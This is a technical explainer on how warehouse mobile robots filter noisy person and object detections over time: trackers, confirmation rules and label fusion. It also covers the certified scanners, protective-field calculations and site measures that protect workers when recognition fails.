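A score that hovers near a single threshold crosses it again and again. Software can avoid this by using two thresholds, a technique that engineers call hysteresis:

- score of 0.5 or more: accept the object
- score below 0.4: drop it
- anything in between: leave the last decision unchanged

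If the score's errors are independent between frames, the ladder with an average score of 0.52 has a 97% chance of reaching 0.5 at least once in the first three frames. After that, its score falls below 0.4 in about one frame in 740, whereas it would fall below a single threshold of 0.5 in nearly a third of frames. An object that scores well from the start is detected without delay.

The lower threshold also makes false detections last longer. A reflection that reaches 0.5 once and then stays at 0.45 remains on the map for the whole approach. The lower threshold doesn't help when the detector returns no box.

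### The confirmation rule

A confirmation rule accepts an object only after the detector has found it in M of the last N frames. If each frame has an independent probability p of a detection, the probability of at least M detections is

P = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N. For a rule of 3 out of 5 and a detection rate of 80%, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%. If a false alarm appears at the same spot in 5% of frames, the same formula gives 0.12%. The rule reduces both misses and false alarms, which moving a single threshold cannot do.

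The next table compares several rules under the same assumptions. The false confirmations are separate events during an hour of driving.

| Rule | Real object passes | False alarm passes | False confirmations an hour | Earliest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% | 1,710 | at once |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.7% | 162 | after 0.1 s and 15 cm |
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 0.01% | 4 | after 0.2 s and 30 cm |
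| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.12% | 23 | after 0.2 s and 30 cm |
| 6 of 10 | 97% | 0.0003% | 0.05 | after 0.5 s and 75 cm |

Many trackers require consecutive detections, which works poorly for an object that is detected only intermittently. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) describes the usual scheme, which confirms a track after a set number of matches in a row and deletes it after a set number of misses in a row. If an object is detected in 80% of frames, getting three detections in a row takes nearly five frames on average, because each miss restarts the count.

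### When misses come in runs

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. At a miss rate of 20%, the probability of five independent misses in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If the overall miss rate stays at 20% but each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.08, which is 256 times as high.

The same change removes nearly all the benefit of the 3-of-5 rule. A real object passes in 82% of cases, barely more than the 80% for a single frame. If false alarms persist in the same way, the rule passes one 4.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a single frame and 0.12% if frames were independent. The robot still waits at least 0.2 seconds for each confirmation.

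The 80% figure is invented, but Chen and colleagues did find that misses cluster. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) expect a stationary robot looking at an unchanging scene to gain no new information after a handful of images, because whatever misled the detector in one image is still there in the next.

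Their remedy is to move the robot. The software learns how strongly detections from neighbouring positions depend on each other, then looks for a path that keeps this total low:

total cost = cost of travel + expected cost of wrongly accepting or rejecting an object

A detour is worthwhile if the new viewpoint would reduce uncertainty enough. Velez and colleagues tested this on indoor doors and text signs and report significantly better detection in simulation and on a real robot. At 4 m from the ladder, moving 1 m sideways changes the viewing angle by 14 degrees, while driving straight ahead mainly enlarges the same view. A narrow aisle may leave no room for the detour.

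An operator can measure how persistent misses are by counting how often one miss follows another in recorded video. This number is a better guide than the detector's average miss rate to how well a confirmation rule will work.

### Predicting where an object will be

Two thresholds and confirmation rules both need to know that the box in this frame belongs to the same object as the box in the last one. Trackers usually establish this with a Kalman filter, a method that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It predicts where the object should be, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. For one coordinate, the steps are

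predicted position = old position + speed × time between frames

K = P / (P + R)

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. K, the Kalman gain, determines how far the estimate moves toward the new measurement. If the predicted position of the ladder has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the measured one 10 cm, then K = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. When the detector's box jumps 20 cm to the left, the estimate moves only 4 cm.

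The filter treats a real jump the same way. If a worker lunges 20 cm to the left, the estimate also moves 4 cm in the first frame and catches up over the next few. When a frame has no detection, the software skips the correction and P grows, so the next measurement counts for more.

In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) built SORT, a widely copied tracker, around this filter. For each frame, SORT predicts a box for every track and calculates how much each predicted box overlaps each new detection. The Hungarian algorithm, an assignment method, then finds the best overall pairing, and SORT rejects any pair that overlaps too little. An unmatched detection starts a new provisional track. SORT needs little computation and ran at 260 frames a second on one processor core.

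The choice of detector affected tracking accuracy far more than refinements to the filter did. When Bewley and colleagues replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural network, SORT's tracking accuracy rose from 15.1% to 34.0%. A buyer who wants steadier perception should therefore look at the detector before adding filters.

SORT also assumes that objects move smoothly in the image, regardless of how the camera moves. This assumption fails when a robot turns. If the robot starts turning at 60 degrees a second, the image shifts by about 63 pixels between frames. A ladder 60 cm wide is only about 60 pixels wide at 6 m, so its old and new boxes don't overlap and SORT starts a new track. The robot can prevent this by using its wheel sensors to correct the prediction for its own rotation.

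### Trackers that hold on longer

In its published tests, SORT deleted a track after a single missed frame. In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017) extended SORT into DeepSORT, which keeps a track for up to 30 missed frames. To recognise a person who reappears, DeepSORT compares their appearance with up to 100 stored descriptions from the same track. A network trained on over 1.1 million images of pedestrians produces these descriptions.

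On a set of pedestrian videos, DeepSORT reduced identity switches, where a tracked person receives a different track number, from 1,423 to 781. It also missed 10% fewer people, but false detections rose by 48%, from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues traced most of these to occasional detector responses at fixed parts of the scene, which the long memory joined into stable, stationary tracks. In a warehouse, the same mechanism could turn a flickering reflection into a steady false track of a person in the middle of an aisle.

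Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, make use of the low-scoring boxes that other trackers discard. Their example is a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as somebody walks in front of them. ByteTrack handles each frame in four steps:

1. It sorts the detections into high-scoring and low-scoring boxes, by default at a score of 0.6.
2. It matches the high-scoring boxes to the predicted positions of all tracks.
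3. It matches the low-scoring boxes to the tracks still without a partner, by overlap alone, because blurred or half-hidden objects have unreliable appearance.
4. It starts new tracks only from high-scoring boxes and discards the low-scoring ones that match nothing.

The procedure is a form of hysteresis in which a weak detection can extend a track but can't start one. In a comparison on pedestrian videos, identity switches fell from 291 with SORT to 159 with the two-step matching. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) also found it less sensitive than SORT to the choice of threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

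ByteTrack might never track a ladder. With the same scores as before, the ladder exceeds 0.6, the default threshold for opening a track, in only 2.3% of frames. Even if errors are independent between frames, there is a 40% chance that the ladder stays below the threshold for all 40 frames of the approach and never gets a track. The default suits well-trained pedestrian detectors, so an operator would have to lower it for difficult classes.

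The handling of lost tracks matters too.

| Tracker | To start a track | To delete a track | Travel before deletion, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | a new detection, then a probation period | 1 missed frame | 15 cm |
| DeepSORT | a match in each of the first 3 frames | more than 30 missed frames | over 4.5 m |
| ByteTrack | a detection that scores above 0.6 | more than 30 missed frames | over 4.5 m |

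Thirty frames last one second in video at 30 frames a second, but three seconds on the robot in the aisle, which runs at 10. In three seconds, the predicted position of a worker walking at 1.2 m/s moves 3.6 m, even if the worker stopped as soon as the detector lost them. ByteTrack keeps lost tracks in memory in case the person reappears but does not output them, so a planner that reads only the output receives no information about the person in the meantime.

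The newest variant, *ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026), goes further in the same direction. It treats all detections above one threshold equally, accepts a match even when the boxes barely overlap, and sets strict conditions for new tracks. The average number of identity switches fell from 91 to 58 in videos where objects enter and leave the picture, and from 103 to 53 in videos where the same objects stay in view throughout. A version that assumes a fixed number of objects reached 30, but a robot couldn't use it in an aisle, where workers come and go.

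The test videos show subjects such as athletes, ants and fish, and O'Shea-Wheller trained a separate detector for each set. On deep-sea footage with dozens of species, the count barely changed (37 before, 38 after). Loose matching is also risky beside a rack, where the tracker could assign the ladder's track to the nearest shelf.

### Filling in missed frames

When the detector misses an object, software can report the object at its predicted position instead of only remembering it. *Albireo* does this only if the object's last real detection scored at least 0.5 and the software has not already filled in two frames in a row. The filter does not treat the filled-in box as a measurement, so its uncertainty keeps growing. If the detector misses the object again after two filled-in frames, the software deletes the track.

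This rescue rule raised average precision to 0.617, mostly by recovering what was lost through frame skipping and track deletion. The versions with and without the rule both skip the detector in some frames to save energy. The same detector reached 0.609 when run on every frame without tracking. With two other detectors, the complete system scored 0.5 to 1.2 points below the detector alone run on every frame.

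Brief misses were also common in the study. In 61% of the frames in which the detector ran, at least one confirmed object had no matching detection and the software filled it in, though some of those objects had probably left the picture or gone behind something.

Filling in five or eight frames instead of two lowered the accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. The dashcam videos had labels for five frames a second, so two frames correspond to 0.4 seconds, or four frames on the robot in the aisle. The developers describe the limit as a short time budget that depends on how objects move, and they make no safety-critical guarantees. Average precision counts an outdated box much like any other false detection, but for a robot near a ladder, a box that stays a second too long is usually a smaller problem than one that disappears a second too early.

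Chen and colleagues fill gaps in a similar way, using an object's average speed over its last five positions. They also filter out short tracks, reporting an object only once its track has lasted more than ten frames. This removes many false detections, but they acknowledge that it also hides real objects at first. On the robot in the aisle, the filter would hide a newly visible person for about a second, or 1.5 m of travel.

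Energy saving adds another delay. While its uncertainty is low, *Albireo* runs on predictions alone for up to 15 frames per object. At 10 frames a second, that is 1.5 seconds, during which the robot could drive more than 2 m without checking for new objects.

### Combining labels over time

Label switching calls for a filter that works on classes. The standard method is Bayesian fusion, which multiplies the evidence from successive frames. For two classes, it comes down to one line:

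new odds of "shelf" = old odds × (score for "shelf" / score for "ladder")

Fusing many independent observations averages out the noise in a network's labels, according to *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of how robots build labelled maps.

The same arithmetic makes a persistent error look certain. If ten frames each favour "shelf" over "ladder" by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. But if the same rack and lighting caused the mistake in all ten frames, together they provide little more evidence than one frame, and the odds should stay near 4 to 1. The map would then show the wrong label as nearly certain when the evidence supports only about 80% confidence. Jamwal makes the same point about his stability measures, since repeated observations can consistently support an incorrect class. *Matisse* (2026), a method for building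 3D models from chosen viewpoints, also warns that nearly identical views can inflate confidence. It discourages choosing such views but does not model the correlation between them.

Overconfidence also makes the label slow to change. After ten frames at 4 to 1 for "shelf", the robot needs ten equally strong frames for "ladder" to get back to even odds. That takes a second, during which the robot travels 1.5 m. Designers can shorten the delay by capping the odds. With a cap of 100 to 1, four correct frames are enough to reverse the label. Designers can also reduce the overconfidence by counting each frame as a fraction of an independent observation. If each counts as three-tenths, ten frames at 4 to 1 give odds of 64 to 1.

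A single frame can do harm as well, as Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping*, point out. Suppose five frames favour "ladder" by 4 to 1, for combined odds of about 1,000 to 1. One blurred frame that favours "shelf" by 10,000 to 1 reverses the label. Their first remedy mixes each frame's scores with a uniform distribution:

adjusted score = (1 − β) × score + β / number of classes

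With two classes and β = 0.1, the blurred frame shifts the odds by a factor of only 19, and "ladder" stays ahead by about 22 to 1. But good frames also count for less, so the robot needs more observations before it settles on a label.

Their second remedy gives less weight to frames where the network's predictions are uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, they run the network 32 times on each image, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measure how much the predictions differ. The next table gives the average overlap, in percent, between predicted and true labels in the finished maps. In both tests, the networks had been trained on images of other places.

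| Method | Simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 32.3 | 20.8 |
| Count one vote per observation | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Standard Bayesian fusion | 36.1 | 25.8 |
| Fusion with both remedies | 42.0 | 30.0 |

Standard fusion did better than averaging or voting despite its overconfidence, and the remedies improved it further, though not for every class. In the real rooms, the overlap for televisions fell from 31.9% with standard fusion to 12.6%. Running a network 32 times per image would also require 320 runs a second for the robot's camera, which may be too many for a small onboard computer.

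### Occupancy grids

The map that most AMRs use for steering contains a filter of its own. For each cell, the software stores the logarithm of the odds that something occupies it. A measurement that hits an object in the cell adds to this number, and a beam that passes through subtracts from it:

new value = old value + 0.85 for a hit, or − 0.4 for a pass

These amounts are typical examples. The software treats a cell as occupied when its value is above zero. It keeps the value between limits, for example −2 and 3.5, so the map can still change. With ten updates a second, a cell at the lower limit becomes occupied after three hits, or 0.3 seconds. A cell at the upper limit becomes free after nine passes, or 0.9 seconds. A walking worker would therefore leave a trail of occupied cells about a metre long, and the robot may brake for it.

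This sum can erase thin objects from the grid. With these values, a cell stays occupied only if at least 32% of its measurements are hits. If a depth camera measures a ladder rail in one frame out of four and apparently measures past it in the other three, the cell soon becomes free and stays free, so the grid shows a gap where the rail is. Designers can add more for a hit or subtract less for a pass, but either change lengthens the trails that moving people leave in the grid.

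### Models that take several frames as input

All of the filters described so far work on a detector's output, after the confidence threshold or the choice of a label has discarded information. A network that takes several frames as input can combine faint evidence earlier. In one common design, the software shifts the internal images of earlier frames until they line up with the current one, then adds them together:

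combined = w₀F₀ + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

F₀ is the internal image of the current frame, F₁ and F₂ are those of earlier frames, and the weights w add up to one. If a blurred frame shows the ladder poorly, the earlier frames can supply what is missing.

Leng and colleagues' road-driving system and the diver detector with memory both gave steadier results, which suggests that this can work. Such designs take more effort to adopt than a separate tracker, which works with any detector that returns boxes and scores. According to *Albireo*, they typically need modules built for one detector, changes to its architecture or complete retraining. Some video models also use later frames, which suits recorded footage. On a robot, waiting for two later frames delays every decision by 0.2 seconds, or 30 cm of travel.

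A network with memory can also carry a mistake forward, and the mistake is harder to trace than a wrong number in a tracker.

### What half a second costs

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m during a half-second confirmation delay. Whether this matters depends on how early the robot sees the object. The ladder comes into view at 6 m, so after the delay the robot still has 5.25 m to brake and needs only 1.1 m.

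At a blind corner, the robot has no such reserve. Suppose a person steps out 1.5 m in front of it and stands still, and the robot brakes at 1 m/s². If it brakes immediately, it stops 37 cm short of the person. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it stops about 7 cm short, and with a delay of half a second, it hits the person at nearly 0.9 m/s. The safety scanner would normally detect the person's legs and stop the robot sooner, so the delay matters most for people the scanner can't detect.

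When filters run in series, their delays add up. An exponential average, a 3-of-5 rule and a capped label filter may each take only a few frames, but together they can easily take half a second. The manufacturer should supply the combined delay of the finished system, because an operator can't work it out from the settings of the separate filters. A simple way to measure it would be to uncover a dummy in front of the parked robot and use a second camera to record how long the robot takes to report the dummy.

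### Quick to accept a person, slow to drop one

Tracker benchmarks count false detections, misses and identity switches, and a common summary score weights them equally. This favours trackers that are strict about starting new tracks, such as ByteTrack and ByteTraX. Near people, however, a false detection wastes a few seconds, while a miss may kill someone. This difference is a reason to use asymmetric rules, under which the robot accepts a person on weak evidence and needs strong evidence to drop one.

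The decision costs that Velez and colleagues include in their planning make the argument precise. If p is the probability that a person is there, accepting the detection is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the robot should react whenever p exceeds 0.1%. Designers can't simply set the threshold there, because a detector's score is often a poor estimate of p, especially at such low values. But the formula shows why a threshold of 0.5, which suits a benchmark, is hard to justify for detecting people.

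The number of frames missed in a row is a rough guide to how long the robot should keep a track after a detection fails. If the detector misses 20% of frames independently, only 0.8% of gaps last longer than three frames. If each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the software has to keep the track for 21 frames, or 2.1 seconds, to cover 99% of gaps. No fixed time is long enough once the worker has risen out of the camera's view.

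The objection to asymmetric rules is that nuisance stops waste working time. A robot that brakes to a halt, waits two seconds and accelerates again loses 3.5 seconds. At 23 false confirmations an hour, the 3-of-5 rule would waste about 2% of the robot's working time. The quicker 2-of-3 rule, at 162 an hour, would waste about 16%. Few operators would accept a loss that large, and others might raise the threshold or switch the function off. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking partly because of false alarms, and frequent alarms from plastic strips may have encouraged the worker in Washington State to skip the emergency stop. These two cases don't prove that nuisance stops lead to workarounds in general, but they make the concern credible.

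The two positions are easier to reconcile if the robot responds in steps. It could brake gently when it first detects a possible person, and stop fully only after confirmation. If a false detection lasts one frame, the robot brakes for 0.1 seconds, recovers, and loses less than a hundredth of a second. Even with 1,710 of these an hour, the robot would lose only about 12 seconds. But the motion would be jerky, which the warehouse staff in Amazon's studies disliked, so a designer would probably use stepped braking only near corners and ladders.

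Asymmetric rules also waste less time as false alarms become rarer, and many false alarms probably have local causes. An operator who records where the robot stops when nobody is there may find that a few reflective panels or posters of people account for most of the stops. Covering these lets the robot keep the quick rule without losing time to those stops. The records should include the raw detections as well as the filtered ones, since disagreement between frames can be a warning.

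## What protects people when recognition fails?

No filter can help if the detector never finds a person, so AMRs also need protection that doesn't depend on labeling objects. The safety scanner stops the robot at a distance, a bumper stops it on contact, and limits on speed and force reduce the harm if the robot still hits someone. Where these measures leave gaps, the site has to keep people and robots apart.

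The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, covers AMRs as well as AGVs. The final draft of its 2023 edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has separate clauses on braking, overspeed detection, foot protection and the detection of people in the truck's path. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that each safety function must meet a performance level, a reliability grade that depends on the hazard.

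### How the scanner stops the robot

According to the operating manual for a small scanner, SICK's *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), the scanner keeps two output signals on while the protective field is clear. It switches them off when it detects an object or a fault in itself, and the robot must stop if either signal disappears. A broken cable therefore stops the robot just as a person in the field would. By contrast, a planner that relies on a camera and a detector usually treats an area with no detections as free.

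The scanner has a confirmation rule of its own. It scans every 30 milliseconds and by default reacts only after two scans, which gives a response time of

response time = number of scans × 30 ms + 10 ms

At the default setting, the scanner reacts in 70 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 10 cm. The highest setting, 16 scans, would prevent many stops caused by dust, but the robot would travel 74 cm before the scanner reacted.

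SICK rates the scanner at performance level d (PL d) and puts its probability of a dangerous failure at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 12.5 million hours. That figure covers only faults in the scanner, not in the robot's controller or brakes. It also excludes cases where the scanner works as designed but misses a worker because their feet are above its scanning plane.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. The scanner can keep the robot stopped until somebody presses a reset button outside the danger area, from a place where they can see all of it, or it can let the robot restart automatically after a delay of 2 to 60 seconds. Fleet operators have a reason to prefer the automatic restart, since a robot may stop for people many times in a shift. But an automatic restart probably killed the dock coordinator in Washington State, and a delay would have helped him only if he had moved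 away in time. After standing still for more than 10 seconds, MiR's robots flash lights and sound a warning before they move.

### Calculating a protective field

The protective field must be long enough for the robot to stop before it reaches a person. For vehicles, SICK calculates this length as the stopping distance plus four supplements. The braking distance for the robot in the aisle follows from an assumed deceleration of 1 m/s². The controller's delay and the allowance for worn brakes are also assumptions, because the actual figures would have to come from the robot's maker.

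| Part of the field | Basis | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the scanner reacts | 0.07 s at 1.5 m/s | 10.5 cm |
| Travel before the controller reacts | 0.1 s at 1.5 m/s (assumed) | 15 cm |
| Braking distance | 1.5² / (2 × 1) | 112.5 cm |
| Scanner's measurement tolerance | manual | 6.5 cm |
| Errors caused by reflectors | manual | 35 cm |
| Feet in front of the detected leg | manual, for a robot close to the floor | 15 cm |
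| Worn brakes | 10% of braking distance (assumed) | 11 cm |
| Total | | about 2.06 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot needs different protective fields for different speeds. With the same assumptions, the field must be 0.79 m long at 0.5 m/s, 1.29 m at 1 m/s and 3.11 m at 2 m/s. The nanoScan3's field can't extend beyond 3 m, so it would be too short at 2 m/s. The manual for a related scanner, SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), tells designers in this situation to reduce the vehicle's speed and calculate again.

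According to a SICK manual on ManualsHive, two versions of the S300 scanner read the vehicle's speed from sensors on its wheels and switch fields to match. A false speed reading could make the scanner switch to a field that is too short, so the nanoScan3 manual requires the signals that switch fields to be as reliable as the safety function itself.

The same supplements, except the one for worn brakes, also apply on each side of the robot, so a robot 60 cm wide needs a field 1.73 m wide. With that field, it would stop for any shelf within 56 cm of its side, although the robot in the aisle is meant to pass shelves at 30 cm. Most of this margin is the allowance for reflectors, which the outdoorScan3 manual requires if there is a reflector, such as reflective tape on a rack, within 6 m of the field. Without that allowance, the margin on each side falls to 21.5 cm and the robot can pass at full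 speed.

These calculations can go wrong, and the German accident insurers' association DGUV reports that protective fields sometimes have the wrong dimensions in practice. MiR warns that its robots' fields don't allow for people's feet, and tells sites to provide safety shoes.

The calculation also assumes that the person notices the robot and stands still. Someone who keeps walking towards it at 1.2 m/s meets it about 0.85 seconds after entering the field, while the robot is still moving at 0.8 m/s. The general standard for machine safety distances does allow for the person's movement. Leuze's *Calculation wizards* gives the standard's assumed approach speed as 2 m/s for distances over half a metre. Because the robot takes 1.67 seconds to react and stop, allowing for that speed would add 3.3 m to the field and extend it far beyond the scanner's range.

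### A finer field for ladders

The usual resolution of 70 mm is too coarse to detect a ladder rail. The nanoScan3 can also run at 20 mm, but its protective field then reaches only 1.25 m. Under the assumptions above, that is long enough for a robot moving at up to about 0.97 m/s. A robot that slowed to this speed wherever people use ladders could therefore have a certified field fine enough to detect the rails.

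This would make the robot take about 50% longer to drive through the area. The finer setting may also make it stop more often for scraps of packaging. The change would protect the worker only from a robot heading for the ladder's legs, not from a wide load passing above the scanner plane. The operator would still need to test the scanner on the ladder itself, because SICK's suggested test object is a black cylinder and polished aluminium reflects light differently.

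### Bumpers and limits on speed and force

A bumper acts only after contact, so it works best at very low speed. If it can compress by 5 cm and the robot brakes at 1 m/s², the robot can stop within that distance only if it is moving at about 0.3 m/s or less. Most of Omron's LD robots don't use their protective fields below that speed. A robot braking at the same rate from 1.5 m/s would travel more than a metre after touching someone.

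Lower speed also reduces the energy of a collision. At 0.5 m/s a robot has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told Mint that his company's wheeled robots don't need much energy for their work. They move at walking speed and have a limited grip. Such limits do little to protect a worker on a ladder, who may fall after a weak push.

### What the site has to do

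The scanner misses objects above and below its plane, and it also misses people when the robot has muted its protective fields. To dock at a charger or a rack, a robot has to come closer than its normal field allows, so it switches off part of the field as it approaches. MiR warns that the robot could then hit anyone standing beside it. The company tells sites to mark docking areas with tape and train people to stay out while a robot docks.

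Floor tape works only if everyone remembers what it means. It is safer to put docking stations where nobody has a reason to walk, or to fence their sides so that people can't stand next to the robot. Separate routes for people and robots keep them apart over a larger area, and are especially useful at aisle ends, where a person may step out inside the robot's protective field.

ISO's draft treats the building as part of the safety system. It states that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safe operation, and it includes a mandatory annex on preparing these zones. A robot that is safe in one warehouse may therefore be unsafe in another with narrower aisles or more overhanging loads.

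For work at height, the simplest rule is that nobody climbs until barriers keep robots out of the aisle. A supervisor could close both ends with barriers that cross the scanner plane, then check that no robot is inside before allowing ladder work. The barriers should stand far enough from the ladder that a falling worker doesn't land in a robot's route. Closing the aisle in the fleet software would also keep robots from queuing at the barriers, but it can't replace them. This procedure suits planned repairs, but staff who need a stepladder for two minutes are likely to skip it. If that happens often, the site would do better to move those goods to lower shelves.

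### Sensors that cover more than one plane

Some certified sensors cover more than a single plane. SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D time-of-flight camera, is certified to PL c, one grade below the nanoScan3. Inxpect makes safety radars certified to PL d. Such a sensor doesn't have to identify an object as a person if it stops the robot for anything inside a set volume.

To replace the scanner at 1.5 m/s, a 3D sensor would need a field of about 2 m, with supplements for its own errors. Its field of view would also have to extend upwards. From a sensor 30 cm above the floor, the feet of the worker on the third step are 12 degrees above horizontal when the ladder is 2.06 m away. If the robot then stops 68 cm from the ladder, the angle is 33 degrees. A sensor with a narrower view could detect the worker and stop the robot, but then no longer detect them, which would allow the robot to restart automatically.

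Ultrasonic sensors measure how long a sound takes to return. They can detect glass, which light passes through, but a thin or sloping rail may return little sound. A wide beam also doesn't show whether the echo came from the ladder or the rack beside it. Radar works through dust and detects movement well. But from a driving robot, the racks appear to move too, and a worker standing still on a ladder moves little relative to them. Both types of sensor are therefore more useful as additions to a scanner than as replacements.

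### Cameras fixed in the building

A camera on the ceiling can keep a worker on a ladder in view even when the robot's own camera has lost them. FORT Robotics (2026), which makes safety controllers, is developing a system that uses building-mounted cameras to adjust how fast robots work. The company calls the system "safety-certifiable", which doesn't mean it has been certified.

FORT's system builds on a design from Halos for Robotics, a set of products from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to a technical post by NVIDIA, a learned perception system detects and tracks people and vehicles across several cameras, and reports events such as a person entering a marked area. Another program combines the events from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late. A separate safety processor then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or mute its onboard safety system.

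In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads trailers, and the system's main purpose is to mute the forklift's onboard sensors. Inside a trailer, these sensors falsely detect walls and cargo as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The system mutes them when the cameras show the forklift inside the trailer and no workers in the loading area. It switches them back on when a worker enters or a monitor finds that the camera images have become unreliable.

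Letting cameras mute the scanner would speed up loading, but a worker the cameras miss would then lose the scanner's protection too. That worker would still have the scanner's protection if the cameras could only slow robots down. Designers must also make sure that discarding a late message restores the scanner, because that message may be the one that reports a person.

The marked area must be large enough for the forklift to stop before a person who enters it reaches the danger. The general standard assumes that people approach at 2 m/s, so if the system takes half a second to react and the forklift another 1.5 seconds to stop, the boundary must be at least 4 m from the danger, plus any supplements.

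### Why a legged robot can't simply switch off

A wheeled robot that loses power usually brakes and stays upright, but a humanoid robot may fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in early versions of Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot. Agility had added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed.

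In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid robot Digit. The stop cuts power to the motors only after the robot has come to a controlled halt, so that it doesn't fall, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This works only while the motors and balance software still function. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a failed knee and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling.

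A falling legged robot can release far more energy than a wheeled robot does in a collision. Digit 5, the newest version, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 1,140 joules. A wheeled robot of the same weight has about 145 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s.

A legged robot also needs to detect people earlier. If it needed the same 2.06 m field as the robot in the aisle, plus room for its own height in case it fell, the field would be nearly 3.9 m long. The time it takes to sit down adds to that distance. Some companies avoid the problem by putting a humanoid's arms on a heavy wheeled base. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines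 on wheels.

### What is certified and what is announced

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It is meant to detect people and move around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Agility calls the aim "cooperative safety" and defines it as working in the same space as people at a safe distance, which is a narrower claim than working in contact with them.

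The person detection will run on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer that is part of Halos for Robotics. NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, but was cautious about certification in its press release (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core (the safety operating software) | TÜV SÜD has inspected them against ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting their readiness for functional safety certification in June 2026 |
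| Safety processor in IGX Thor | "SIL 3 capable": suitable for a system of that grade, which still needs its own assessment |
| Design for building cameras | open source, in early access |
| Trailer-loading example | a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland has inspected |
| Digit 5's person detection | due for inspection in NVIDIA's laboratory before final certification by an outside body |
| Digit 5 as a whole | CE mark, needed for sale in the EU, "expected" |

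NVIDIA's laboratory is accredited as an inspection body, but it inspects how customers use NVIDIA's own products. An outside agency must issue the final certificate.

Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the NVIDIA computer was part of a safety case the company was still building, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. He described the sensors only as several vision-based types, so outsiders can't yet calculate how early Digit 5 would detect a person. The first standard for industrial robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is also unfinished, and Mint reports the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028.

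In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that customers would get early units in December 2026, but at the September launch Agility scheduled early access for the first half of 2027 and general sale for the end of 2027. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours are evidence that the robot can do its job but little evidence of how reliably it would detect a person beside it.

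### Should learned detection carry a safety function?

Agility and NVIDIA want learned detection of people to become part of the certified safety system. MiR's design is more conservative because only the scanners are safety-rated.

The best argument for certifying learned detection is that some hazards can't be handled without it. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker from Agility Robotics says that a humanoid approaching someone in an aisle must recognise "a human, not a stone pillar" before it can respond properly. A scanner can't make that distinction, and it misses a worker above its scanning plane. Simple sensors also cause more nuisance stops. The company accepts that learned detection needs special evidence. It proposes to measure how often the models fail and why, and to keep checking them after deployment for conditions nobody anticipated.

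Certifying the chip and operating software reduces the risk that a fault corrupts the calculation, but it doesn't make the detector correct. If the network has never learned to recognize a worker on a ladder, a certified computer will reliably produce the same wrong answer. Extra cameras help only if they don't all miss the worker for the same reason, such as poor lighting or an unusual posture.

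Detection that can mute a scanner must also be very reliable. Suppose workers enter a loading area ten times an hour while the forklift's scanner is muted, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. A worker would then be unprotected once every 1,000 hours, while the scanner has one dangerous failure in 12.5 million hours, a rate more than 10,000 times lower. Most of the missed entries would end without injury.

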